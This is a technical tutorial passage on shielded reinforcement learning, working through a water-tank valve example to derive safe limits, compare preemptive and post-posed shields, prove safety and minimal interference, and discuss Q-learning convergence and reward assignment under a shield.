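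Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds ($q_f$) and the reading is 1. The wear rule forces one more closed second, after which the reading may be 0, so this position is lost. If the valve has been closed for one second ($q_e$), two forced seconds remain. A reading of 1 is then also lost, and so is a reading of 2, because it may fall to 1 with one forced second left.

When the valve is open and free to close ($q_d$), the agent must not close it at a reading of 3, because the next reading may be 2 with the valve forced to stay closed for two more seconds. The agent may close it at 4, because the worst readings are then 3, 2 and 1, and at 1 the agent can open the valve again, after which the level no longer falls.

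The upper limit follows in the same way. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the highest possible readings over the next three steps are 95, 97 and 99, and the agent may close the valve at 99. If it opens the valve at 94, they are 96, 98 and 100, and the tank is full. The agent may therefore close the valve only at 4 litres or above and open it only at 93 or below, which are the limits given earlier for one-litre bands.

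Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two numbers. They write that the shield makes the agent keep the valve open until the level reaches 4 and prevents it from opening the valve when the level is above 93.

The algorithm arrives at these limits in three passes. A game state stores the reading at which the agent chose the current setting, and the table lists the stored readings that each pass removes:

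| Valve so far | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_a$, closed for 3 steps or more | 1 | | |
| $q_f$, closed for 2 steps | 1 | 2 | |
| $q_e$, closed for 1 step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $q_d$, open for 3 steps or more | 98, 99 | | |
| $q_c$, open for 2 steps | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | |
| $q_b$, open for 1 step | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 94, 95 |

A fourth pass removes no more states. Of the 594 states with a safe reading, 18 are lost and 576 remain, including the starting state $(q_a, (50, close))$. If the starting state had been lost, no shield could exist for this rule and abstraction.

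In the hand calculation, $q_e$ was lost at readings of 1 and 2 litres. The table also removes 3, because the reading in a game state is a second old by the time the agent next chooses. A tank that held 3 litres when the valve closed may hold 2 by then.

The same shift appears in an example Alshiekh and colleagues give from their own game, where the agent must not close the valve in a state $(q_3, q_d)$. This fits a tank that now holds 3 litres, with a valve that is free to close. They add that the tank may not run dry, since the level could stay the same for a step, but the agent can't rely on that. Their formal definition pairs levels and actions differently from the drawing. Under that definition, 3 would be the previous reading, the next could be 3, 4 or 5, and closing would be a mistake only at 3. The limits of 4 and 93 hold under both conventions, provided they refer to the reading the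 agent sees when it chooses.

If the wear rule required $n$ seconds instead of three, the agent could close the valve from $n+1$ litres and open it up to $99 - 2n$. With $n = 10$ the limits would be 11 and 79. With $n = 49$ the agent could open the valve only at exactly 1 litre and close it only from 50, but could still keep the rule forever. With $n = 50$ every state is lost, because 50 open seconds may add 100 litres. An agent that starts at 50 litres with the valve closed can still delay failure by waiting until the level has fallen to 1, which takes at least 49 seconds, and then opening the valve. The tank may be full 50 seconds later. A check covering only the next minute would not detect this problem at the start. The algorithm needs no such horizon, because it continues until nothing changes.

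### Where 602 states come from

Alshiekh and colleagues report that the tank's game has 602 states after they merge all lost endings into one error state and all impossible readings into one paradise state. They don't break the number down, but it fits their two automata. Six safe states for the valve and 100 states for the level give 600 pairs, and the two merged states bring the total to 602. Without merging, the error states would take part in the product as well, and the count would be $7 \times 101 = 707$. (The paper gives the merged error states as $F \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}$. This must be a slip, because $F$ contains the safe states.)

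The version solved above has 596 states. The valve setting stored in its abstraction adds no states, and readings of 0 and 100 always lead to the error state. That leaves 99 levels for each of the six valve states, or 594 states, and the two merged states bring the total to 596. One more level for each valve state would account for the difference of six.

These 594 states have 119,988 outgoing transitions, one from each state for every pair of label and action. All but 2,964 of them lead to the paradise state, so a program that lists only the possible labels stores far fewer transitions.

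### When the agent moves first

Könighofer and colleagues let the agent move first and the environment second. Their drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, with a building in cells 5A and 5B. The part of the game they draw has two actions, north and east. From 4A, the wind can carry the drone into 5B whichever action the drone chooses. They therefore call 4A a dangerous state, because the drone hasn't hit anything yet but no action rules out a crash. Flying east from 3A is also unsafe, since it may take the drone to 4A. Further passes add the cells from which the environment can force a crash in two steps, then three.

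A pass of this version keeps a state if some single action works for every response of the environment. A pass of the version by Alshiekh and colleagues keeps a state if, for every label, there is an action that works. The order of "there is" and "for every" differs because the two versions define a state differently. In this version, the drone's state is the cell it is in now, which the agent sees before it acts. In the other, the tank's state is the situation before the next reading. Both games produce the same alternating sequence of observations and actions and differ only in where they divide it into rounds. The hand calculation for the tank, however, used the drone's convention, with the current reading as part of the position.

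The order of moves matters if the agent has to choose before it sees the label. Suppose a rule requires the valve to be open exactly when a warning lamp is lit, and the lamp can change at any time. An agent that sees the lamp first can always comply, but one that has to set the valve first can only guess, so every state is losing. Alechina and Logan keep the product game of Alshiekh and colleagues, in which each label describes the state the agent acts in, but have the agent choose its action before the environment picks the label. The resulting winning region is safe, because the agent's action must work for every label the environment can pick, but it can be smaller than necessary. For the tank, both orders give the same region, because each winning state has a valve setting that works for all the readings that may follow.

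### Rules about speed and acceleration

The algorithm needs a rule that either holds or fails in each game state. A limit on acceleration is not such a rule if the state is only a position. Suppose a car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. At four cells per step, it needs another $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ cells to stop, and at three cells per step, it needs $2 + 1 = 3$. If the car is five free cells from a wall, it can still stop at the lower speed but will hit the wall at the higher one.

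Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, solve such games by storing past positions. They define speed, acceleration and higher derivatives as differences between successive positions. With a time step of 1 and positions $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the first two are

$$\partial^1_t = s_t - s_{t-1}, \qquad \partial^2_t = s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}.$$

A rule of order $k$ may use derivatives up to the $k$-th, so whether it holds depends on the last $k+1$ positions. In baseline synthesis, each game state is a list of these positions. Each state therefore determines whether the rule holds, so the algorithm for safety games applies unchanged.

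Cano and colleagues prove that $k$ positions are enough, because the next position completes the list of $k+1$. The current position counts as one of the $k$, so a speed limit alone requires only the current position, while an acceleration limit also requires the previous one. Suppose a car is at 10 and its acceleration must stay between −1 and 1. If it came from 8, its next position must be 11, 12 or 13. If it was already at 10, its next position must be 9, 10 or 11.

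The valve's automaton has the same structure. The wear rule concerns four successive settings, so the automaton needs to store only three. Of the eight combinations of three settings, two (open–closed–open and closed–open–closed) break the rule, and the other six correspond exactly to the states $q_a$ to $q_f$.

For every $k \ge 2$, some rules of order $k$ can't be enforced with fewer than $k$ stored positions. Cano and colleagues prove this with a game in which the environment shows a bit, 0 or 1, and the agent must announce it after passing through a corridor of $k-1$ cells, which is the same for both bits. An agent that stores $k$ positions still has the bit as its oldest entry. An agent that stores $k-1$ has only the corridor, so it must announce the same bit in both cases, and the environment can win by showing the other one. The rule is artificial, but it counts as an order-$k$ rule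 because Cano and colleagues allow any condition on $k+1$ successive positions. The proof does not show that every limit on acceleration needs the full memory. In some games, for example, a car may be able to obey the limit by standing still.

With $|S|$ positions, the memory can hold up to $|S|^k$ different lists, and the running time grows with $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$. Most of these lists never occur, because a car can't jump across the road, so a program can check only the lists in which each position can follow the one before. If a position has at most $B$ successors and at most $B$ predecessors, the running time then grows only with $|S| \cdot B^k \cdot |A|$.

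Solving the rules in order also saves work. Cano and colleagues first find the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then the pairs of positions that also respect the speed limit, then the triples that also respect the limit on acceleration. If the recent part of a list is already lost under the simpler rules, the list can't be won under the stricter ones, so the program discards it before the next stage. They prove that this gives the same winning region as solving all the rules at once.

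Cano and colleagues tested the three methods on a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid, with a time limit of 60 seconds. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells with limits up to the fourth derivative, storing $k+1$ positions ran out of time, storing $k$ positions took 48.1 seconds, and solving order by order took 19.1 seconds. On a slightly longer grid, only solving order by order finished, in 24.3 seconds. The saving depends on how many candidates the simpler rules exclude. On both grids, these rules removed nearly 90% of the candidates at the later stages. With higher speeds and looser limits on the longer grid, the rules removed nothing, and all three methods ran out of time.

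Combining several limits into one formula also causes a problem at the start of a run. A formula of order 2 applies only from the third position onwards, because acceleration cannot be computed before then. On its own, it would allow the car to be at the wall in its first two positions, even if one of its conditions forbids the wall. Cano and colleagues therefore add a final pass for the opening steps, which checks each limit as soon as there are enough positions to evaluate it.

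## The shield built from the game, and what is proved about it

Solving the game yields a set of states $W$. To turn $W$ into a decision for the agent every second, Alshiekh and colleagues run the game alongside the real environment. The shield's states are the game states. It starts in $g_0$ and, after every step, moves to the next state according to the label it has read and the action it has released. Before each action, it checks whether the next game state would still be in $W$. It doesn't need to check further ahead because the passes that computed $W$ already accounted for later steps.

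### Two output functions

A *preemptive shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. In game state $g$, after reading label $l$, it returns

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\,a \in A \mid \delta^g(g,l,a) \in W\,\}.$$

The learner picks an action $a$ from this list, and the shield moves to $\delta^g(g,l,a)$.

A *post-posed shield* checks the action $a$ that the learner has already chosen and returns a single action:

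$$\lambda(g,l,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta^g(g,l,a) \in W,\\ a' & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each $g$ and $l$, the designer fixes in advance an action $a'$ with $\delta^g(g,l,a') \in W$. After releasing an action, the shield moves to the corresponding state, $\delta^g(g,l,\lambda(g,l,a))$. Waga and colleagues point out that a post-posed shield needs no more information than a preemptive one, because its output is always one of the actions on the preemptive shield's list.

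Alshiekh and colleagues suggest deleting the states that the shield can no longer reach. For the tank, only the winning states remain. The preemptive shield then amounts to this table, in which the reading is the one the agent has when it chooses:

| Valve so far | Reading | Allowed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 steps or more ($q_a$) | 1 | open |
| | 2 to 93 | open, close |
| | 94 to 99 | close |
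| Open for 3 steps or more ($q_d$) | 1 to 3 | open |
| | 4 to 97 | open, close |
| | 98 or 99 | close |
| Open for 1 or 2 steps ($q_b$, $q_c$) | any | open |
| Closed for 1 or 2 steps ($q_e$, $q_f$) | any | close |

Suppose the valve has been closed for some time and the previous and current readings are both 94, so the game state is $(q_a, (94, close))$. Opening the valve would lead to $(q_b, (94, open))$, which the third pass removed. Keeping it closed leads back to $(q_a, (94, close))$, which is in $W$. The preemptive shield therefore returns a list with one entry, *close*. The post-posed shield lets the learner propose either setting, but replaces *open* with *close*. When the reading falls to 93, both shields allow both settings.

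The post-posed shield has to record the setting it released rather than the one the learner proposed. Otherwise it would move to $(q_b, (94, open))$ while the real valve was closed. At another reading of 94, it would then force the valve open to complete the required three seconds, having already counted one second when the valve was closed. If the next readings were 96 and 98, it would keep the valve open for one more step and then close it. The valve would have been open for only two seconds, so the shield would have broken the wear rule.

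### Choosing the replacement

With only two settings, the shield can only replace one with the other. When there are more actions, several may be safe, and the proof of safety holds whichever of them the shield picks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action with the highest Q-value as possible replacements. The shield can use a fixed action only where that action is safe, and in the tank neither setting is safe everywhere.

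Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish replacement from *projection*, which executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous actions such as a steering angle. Discrete actions such as "open" and "close" may have no sensible distance between them.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranking of actions $(a^1, \dots, a^k)$ instead of a single action, and the shield executes the first one that is safe. For example, if a robot on a grid ranks north first, then east, then south, and a wall makes north unsafe, the shield sends it east, provided that east is safe. If every action in the ranking is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action from outside it. A learner with a Q-table can rank all the actions in a state by sorting them by their Q-values.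 With a complete ranking, the post-posed shield executes the same action that the learner would have picked by taking the highest-ranked action on a preemptive shield's list.

### What each form demands of the learner

A preemptive shield works only with an algorithm that can restrict its choice to a given list of actions, which is called *action masking*. Q-learning needs two small changes to do this: the agent chooses only among the allowed actions, and the maximum in the update ranges only over the actions allowed in the next state. Könighofer and colleagues report that deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, a common method for training a neural network to choose actions, both have masked versions. They warn that a preemptive shield can be hard to integrate with an algorithm that has no masked version.

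A post-posed shield requires nothing of the learner, because it sits between the learner's output and the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner needs no information about the shield, and that the shield also works with a policy that has stopped learning. The disadvantage during training is that when the shield replaces an action, the learner receives the result of an action it did not propose, which raises the question of which action should get the reward.

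The literature uses "post-shielding" in two senses. Könighofer and colleagues use it for the post-posed form, which is defined by the shield's place in the loop, and Cano and colleagues use "post-shield" the same way. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, use "post-shielding" for adding a shield after training. They use "pre-shielding" when the shield already restricts the agent while it learns.

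A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action afterwards, and either kind can be active in training or in deployment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes this and builds a post-posed shield for deployment only. Brorholt and colleagues report that pre-shielding gave better controllers than post-shielding, but they compare agents trained with a shield to agents trained without one, so their result doesn't show that listing allowed actions is better than replacing unsafe ones.

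### Why the rule holds

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule. Their proof relies on four premises, some of which they leave implicit:

- *Coverage*: the abstraction accepts every sequence of labels and actions that the environment can produce.
- *Start*: the initial game state $g_0$ is in $W$.
- *Labels*: in every step, the shield reads the true label, $l_i = f(s_i)$.
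- *Execution*: the environment carries out exactly the action $a_i$ that the shield released.

Let $g_i$ be the shield's state before step $i$. By the start premise, $g_0$ is in $W$. Suppose $g_i$ is in $W$ and the label $l_i$ arrives. Since $W \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(W)$, at least one action is allowed. The shield releases only allowed actions, so $g_{i+1} = \delta^g(g_i, l_i, a_i)$ is also in $W$. By induction, the shield stays in $W$ forever and always has an allowed action.

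The label and execution premises connect the shield's records to the environment by ensuring that the two automata inside the shield have read the sequence that really occurred. Every state in $W$ belongs to $F^g$, so at each step either the rule's automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction is in its error state. The coverage premise rules out the error state for any real sequence, so the rule's automaton is in a safe state at every step and the rule holds.

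This proof does not depend on the learner's policy. The guarantee therefore holds from the start of training, even if the agent chooses at random or tries to make the tank overflow. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shield with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent may be safe most of the time and rarely need correction.

### What fails without each premise

If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the proof still shows that the rule was intact until that moment. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the rule's error state can be reached only after the abstraction's error state, but the tank can reach both in the same step, for example if the reading drops from 50 to 0. From then on the shield is in the paradise state, where it never runs out of actions only because it allows all of them. It also stops enforcing the valve-wear rule, which has nothing to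 do with the water. The agent may already have made a fatal choice before the first impossible reading, such as closing the valve at 2 litres in the half-litre model with the wrong outflow.

The start premise fails if, for example, an operator switches the shield on just after opening the valve at 95 litres. The game state is then $(q_b, (95, open))$, which is lost, and the next reading may be 95, 96 or 97. At 95 the shield can still keep the valve open and return to $W$. At 96 or 97 it has no action to allow, since closing breaks the wear rule at once and two more open seconds may fill the tank. A designer can check this premise before the agent acts, because the solver reports whether $g_0$ is in $W$. If a system is outside $W$ anyway, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking or landing, which may limit the damage but can't restore the guarantee.

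A shield can fail because of a wrong label even when its game was solved correctly. If the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield allows the valve to open, and the level may reach 101 three seconds later. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone with a vision system. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle. A designer can allow for an error of known size. If the gauge is wrong by at most 1 litre, the rule can require readings from 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 99, and the abstraction can include the larger jumps between readings that the error makes possible.

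The execution premise fails if the valve jams. Suppose the valve has been open for some time, the reading is 98 and the shield releases *close*, but the valve stays open. The next reading may be 100. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar fault in its simulated grids, called "sticky actions", where the agent sometimes repeats an action it chose only once. The wind that blows the drone off course doesn't violate the execution premise, because the drone does carry out the action "north". The uncertain result is part of the model, so only the coverage premise could fail. A designer can likewise add the jam to the abstraction as a possible outcome of *close*. But if the valve could stay jammed open forever, no state would be winning, because no setting would then prevent an overflow.

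### Why no correct shield could block less

Minimal interference needs a separate proof, because the proof of safety does not use the fact that $W$ is the largest set of its kind. The safety proof would also hold for a shield that allowed only one safe setting at each reading and left the learner nothing to decide. Krasowski and colleagues similarly define a safety check that may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

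Alshiekh and colleagues prove it by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment in which the shield was right to block it. They turn the abstraction into an MDP $\mathcal{M}'$. A state of $\mathcal{M}'$ is a pair $(q_{\mathcal{M}}, l)$ of an abstraction state and the current label. When the learner takes an action $a$, the abstraction moves to $q'_{\mathcal{M}} = \delta_{\mathcal{M}}(q_{\mathcal{M}}, (l,a))$, and $\mathcal{M}'$ draws the next label uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows in $q'_{\mathcal{M}}$.

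The abstraction covers $\mathcal{M}'$, because $\mathcal{M}'$ never draws a label that the abstraction excludes. $\mathcal{M}'$ could also have produced everything the shield has read so far. The real environment produced that sequence, so the abstraction accepts it by the coverage premise. Every label sequence that the abstraction accepts has positive probability in $\mathcal{M}'$ if the learner takes the corresponding actions. What the shield has read so far therefore does not rule out that it is operating in $\mathcal{M}'$ instead of the real environment.

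Now suppose the learner takes the blocked action. The game is then outside $W$, so an opponent could force a violation within some number of rounds $i$ by choosing the right labels. $\mathcal{M}'$ has no opponent, but in each round it draws the label the opponent would have chosen with a probability of at least $1/|L|$. Whatever the learner does afterwards, the probability of a violation is at least

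$$\left(\frac{1}{|L|}\right)^{i} > 0.$$

A shield that allowed the action would therefore not be safe in $\mathcal{M}'$, although the abstraction covers $\mathcal{M}'$.

For the tank, the exact probabilities are much higher than this bound. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the reading in $\mathcal{M}'$ is equally likely to rise by 0, 1 or 2 in each of the next three seconds. If it rises by 2 all three times, which happens with probability 1/27, the tank overflows whatever the agent does after opening the valve. If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, the reading is equally likely to fall by 1 or stay the same in each of the next three seconds, and the tank runs dry with probability 1/8.

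One detail of the published construction seems to need correcting. Alshiekh and colleagues let $\mathcal{M}'$ draw a label if the abstraction accepts at least one action after it. But the learner may choose any action, so $\mathcal{M}'$ could then produce a sequence that the abstraction rejects. Requiring the abstraction to accept every action after the label avoids this. The stricter condition doesn't weaken the opponent, because after any label it rules out, the agent could choose an action that the abstraction rejects and reach the paradise state. The two conditions are equivalent in the tank's abstraction, where whether an input is possible depends only on the label.

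This result is a special case of a known fact about safety games. According to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), a strategy that forbids exactly the moves from winning states to lost ones is *maximally permissive*, meaning it includes every winning strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that a safety game has only one such strategy. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that already keeps the rule in every behaviour the abstraction allows.

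### What minimal interference is worth

Minimal interference applies to each decision separately and doesn't make behaviour smooth over time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may cause oscillations at the edge of the safe region. In the tank, a learner that always proposed *open* would fill it to 98 or 99 litres. The shield would then keep the valve closed until the reading had fallen to 93, and the cycle would repeat. A shield that intervened earlier might produce steadier behaviour, but it would have to block safe actions.

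The shield's interference is also minimal relative to the abstraction, not to the real tank. The shields for one-litre, five-litre and 20-litre bands all interfere minimally, each relative to its own abstraction, although the 20-litre shield already forbids opening the valve at 40 litres. The theorem guarantees that solving the game adds no unnecessary restrictions, but it does not limit how many the abstraction introduces.

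Even with a precise abstraction, a shield with an absolute guarantee rules out unlikely violations as strictly as likely ones. Suppose the level of a real tank with an open valve rises by 2 litres in only one second out of a thousand, independently of what happened before. Opening the valve at 94 litres then leads to an overflow with probability $(1/1000)^3$, or one in a billion, but the shield still blocks the action. Most engineers would probably call this excessive for a single household tank. If a million such tanks each opened their valves at 94 litres once a minute, however, one would overflow about every 17 hours.

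In a finite MDP, requiring the rule to hold only with probability 1 does not loosen the shield. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains that every violation of a safety property shows after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability. A strategy that keeps the rule with probability 1 therefore keeps it in every possible run. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives a stronger result. If no strategy keeps the rule in every run, then there is a fixed positive risk that no strategy can go below, such as the one in a billion for the tank.

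Exact probabilities would therefore not help a shield with an absolute guarantee, as long as they are all positive. They could help only a shield that allows a stated risk. Information that rules out an outcome does help. For example, if a flow limiter holds the inflow to 1 litre per second, the level can rise by at most 3 litres in three seconds, and a shield built from the new abstraction allows the valve to open at readings up to 96 litres. Without such information, $\mathcal{M}'$ remains a possible description of the tank, and any shield that allowed the valve to open at 94 litres would lose its guarantee.

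## When and to what a shielded learner converges

The safety proof holds for any learner, including one that never improves, so it does not show that a shielded learner finds a good policy. Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning assume the learner acts in a fixed MDP, and a shield changes what the learner's actions do. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat the environment and the shield together as one larger MDP, the *product MDP*. An algorithm that converges in every MDP also converges in this one.

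### The environment and the shield as one MDP

A state of the product MDP is a pair $(s, g)$ of an environment state and a shield state, and the initial state is $(s_I, g_0)$. With a preemptive shield, the actions available in $(s,g)$ are those on the shield's list, $\lambda(g, f(s))$. Taking one of them, $a$, has the transition probabilities

$$P'\bigl((s,g),\,a,\,(s',g')\bigr) = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } g' = \delta^g(g, f(s), a),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

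and earns the reward $R(s,a,s')$, as it would without a shield.

With a post-posed shield, the learner can choose any action $a$ in $A$ in every state, but the environment executes $e = \lambda(g, f(s), a)$. The transition probabilities and the reward are as above, with $e$ in place of $a$. In both cases the next pair depends only on the current pair and the learner's action, so the product is Markov.

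In the earlier tank example, the level is measured in whole litres and all combinations of inflow and outflow are equally likely. When the tank holds 94 litres and the valve has been closed for some time, a preemptive shield allows the learner only *close*, which leads to 93 or 94 litres with equal probability. With a post-posed shield, *open* and *close* both have this result. At 93 litres the two actions have different results, and *open* leads to 93, 94 or 95 litres.

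The shield's state also contains the previous reading, which the learner can ignore once it has the current one. For the tank, the current level and the valve's state ($q_a$ to $q_f$) are enough. The shield allows 585 such pairs, with all 99 safe levels in $q_a$ and $q_d$ and slightly fewer in each of the other four states. A Q-table for the post-posed shield has two entries per pair, or 1,170. For the preemptive shield, 771 entries are enough, since most pairs have only one allowed valve setting.

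### The conditions of the Q-learning theorem

Let $\alpha_i(x,a)$ be the learning rate that the agent uses the $i$-th time it tries action $a$ in state $x$. The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan requires $0 \le \alpha_i(x,a) < 1$ and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(x,a) = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i(x,a)^2 < \infty \qquad \text{for all } x, a.$$

The rates $1/(i+1)$ meet both conditions on the sums. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, and the table entries then keep fluctuating if the environment is random. Besides bounded rewards and endless exploration, the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair.

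The proof uses an imaginary stack of cards. Each card records one experience: the state, the action, the next state and the reward. To simulate action $a$ in state $x$, one goes down the stack to the first card with that state and action and tosses a coin, weighted by the card's learning rate, to decide whether to replay it or look for an older one. After a replay, the simulation continues with the cards below. Watkins and Dayan show that the learner's table always contains the exact optimal values for this card game, and that the game's probabilities and mean rewards approach the real ones as the stack grows. This works only if all the cards for the same state and action are samples from the same fixed distribution. (*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) sets out a nearly self-contained proof, whereas much of the other literature relies on more powerful theory.)

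Most of the conditions carry over to the product. It is finite because $S$ and the shield are finite. Its rewards come from the original environment, so they are bounded if the original rewards are. With a preemptive shield, the available actions differ from state to state, and Watkins and Dayan note that their theorem extends to this case. The learner sets its own learning rates, but it must count visits separately for each pair $(s,g)$.

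Shielding makes the exploration condition much less dangerous to meet. In the original MDP, the learner would have to keep opening the valve at 99 litres. In the product with a preemptive shield, such actions don't exist. With a post-posed shield, the learner may propose them repeatedly, but the shield executes a different action each time.

A shield can also make some states harder to revisit. Suppose the wind lets a drone fly safely through a gap in one direction, but flying back would risk a crash. The shield then stops the drone from returning to practise on the first side, as an unshielded drone could. The theorem does not require the experiences to form one continuous run, so restarting the drone on the first side from time to time solves the problem. The tank needs no restarts, because a learner that keeps exploring at random visits all 585 pairs repeatedly.

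Q-learning therefore converges to the optimal values of the product MDP. A policy in the product controls the original environment without ever executing a blocked action, and its choices may depend on the shield's state. The learner converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less than the unshielded optimum. In the earlier example of the risky shortcut, the unshielded optimum gains half a point per attempt on average, and the shielded learner gives up this half point however long it trains.

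Alshiekh and colleagues argue for convergence in a few paragraphs, without stating a theorem. They write that all learning algorithms that converge on standard MDPs can be shown to converge with a shield. Könighofer and colleagues repeat the claim and add that the shield's corrections and restrictions must not change over time. The check above fills in the details for Q-learning, but other algorithms need their own check. For example, SARSA, which Alshiekh and colleagues also tried on the tank, updates its table using the action it actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action in the table. Singh et al. point out that convergence proofs for methods like SARSA, which are called *on-policy*, have to specify more about how the learner explores.

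None of this covers how long convergence takes. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield may slow exploration by overwriting the agent's actions, and that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

### A learner that cannot see the shield's state

Alshiekh and colleagues begin by assuming that the learner receives the pair $(s,g)$, but when describing the post-posed shield, they write that it sees only the environment's state and need not know that a shield exists. Seeing only the state is enough for safety, but the convergence argument depends on the learner receiving $(s,g)$.

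Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the learner, which sees only the level, proposes *open*. If the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, the shield lets the proposal through and the level rises by 1 litre on average. If the valve closed a second ago, the shield keeps it closed and the level falls by half a litre on average. Let $p$ be the share of these proposals that the shield replaces. The average change in the level after "*open* at 50 litres" is then

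$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-0.5) = 1 - 1.5\,p.$$

The learner's behaviour determines $p$. If it usually closes the valve at 52 litres, the level will sometimes reach 50 while the wear rule still keeps the valve closed. If it closes the valve at 70, the level takes at least 20 seconds to fall to 50, and by then the wear rule always allows the valve to open. As the policy changes during training, the same table entry describes a different mixture of outcomes. The cards for one state and action in the card game then no longer come from one distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply.

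The table may still converge in practice, for instance if the learner's exploration policy stops changing. But a policy that reads only the level has to propose the same setting whether the valve has been open or closed for the last minute. Near the lowest-cost level, it may be best to leave the valve as it is in both cases, which such a policy cannot do.

A preemptive shield reveals part of its state through the list it returns. At 50 litres, the learner can infer from a list containing only *close* that the valve must stay closed, but not whether it must stay closed for one more second or two. A list with both settings doesn't show which one the valve is in now.

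The remedy is to add the valve's state to the learner's input. An unshielded learner with a penalty for valve wear would need the same information, because whether a setting breaks the wear rule depends on the previous three settings.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe an exception. If the rule restricts only the label at each moment, and the last label determines the state of the abstraction, the shield can be reduced to a single state, so the learner has nothing more to observe. The tank would be such a case without the wear rule, because the agent could open the valve at any reading up to 97 litres and close it at any reading from 2 upwards, whatever it did before. One of their grid worlds has a rule of each kind. The first forbids hitting a wall, and whether a move would do so depends only on the robot's position. The second forbids staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps,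 so the shield has to count steps and the learner needs to see the count.

### Replacements that change during training

When a post-posed shield receives no safe proposal, Alshiekh and colleagues require it to draw the replacement from a probability distribution that may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the proposal, but not on time. A fixed replacement meets this condition, as does a uniform draw from the safe actions. Executing whichever safe action currently has the highest Q-value does not, because the replacement for the same proposal can change as the Q-values are updated. The convergence argument also does not cover a shield that is revised during training.

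A learner that updates only the entry for the executed action needs no fixed replacement, because the Q-learning theorem allows any method of selecting actions that tries each one infinitely often. But the entries for blocked actions never change. Suppose all rewards are negative because they represent energy costs, and the table starts at 0. The entry for opening the valve at 94 litres then stays at 0, above every true value. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, so the learner treats 94 litres as a level with no further energy costs. To avoid this, it has to take the maximum over allowed actions only, as it would with a preemptive shield.

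The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks. Watkins and Dayan point out that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly if the values are not stored in a look-up table. A shield can preserve a convergence guarantee only if the learner already has one. The simulated car and the *Seaquest* player that Alshiekh and colleagues trained both used a deep network, so their convergence argument does not apply to these two agents, although the safety proof does.

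### Which reward a replaced action should get

A learner that updates the entry for its proposed action needs a reward for that update even when the shield executed a different action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider assigning the proposal either a punishment or the reward that the executed action earned. Krasowski and colleagues list a further variant, which assigns it the executed action's reward minus a penalty.

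Suppose the only safe action in some state earns −10 and ends the episode. The learner can propose this action or an unsafe one, which the shield replaces with it. The table starts at 0. After long training, the entries are as follows:

| Recorded for a replaced proposal | Entry for the unsafe action | Entry for the safe action | The learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −10 | unsafe |
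| A punishment of −1 | −1 | −10 | unsafe |
| The executed action's reward | −10 | −10 | neither |
| The executed action's reward, minus 1 | −11 | −10 | safe |

A punishment of −1 doesn't deter the learner from choosing the unsafe action, because it values the safe action at −10. The punishment can also mislead the learner about earlier decisions. Suppose the learner reaches this state by taking the left road, while the right road leads to a state where every action is safe and earns −5. The learner values the left road at −1 and the right road at −5, so it goes left every time and receives −10. It has converged to the best policy for an MDP with the wrong rewards.

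The punishment works if it is lower than the reward of the replacement, for example −11 in this state. A designer who knows the lowest reward in the environment can set the punishment below it, so that no replaced proposal looks better than its replacement. Subtracting a penalty from the real reward is simpler because the designer doesn't need to know the lowest reward. Proposing an action that gets replaced is then worth less than proposing the replacement directly, by exactly the penalty, so even a tiny penalty deters a tabular learner. The best executed behaviour stays the same, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs the penalty.

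When the proposed action is credited with the reward of the executed action, the updates match the product MDP defined above, so the convergence argument applies unchanged. This scheme gives the learner no incentive to avoid unsafe proposals, and Alshiekh and colleagues expect some of them to remain in the final policy. They are harmless as long as the shield replaces them. In one of the grid worlds Alshiekh and colleagues tested, agents trained with a penalty for replaced proposals settled on a suboptimal path, but the path also depended on how many ranked actions the agent submitted.

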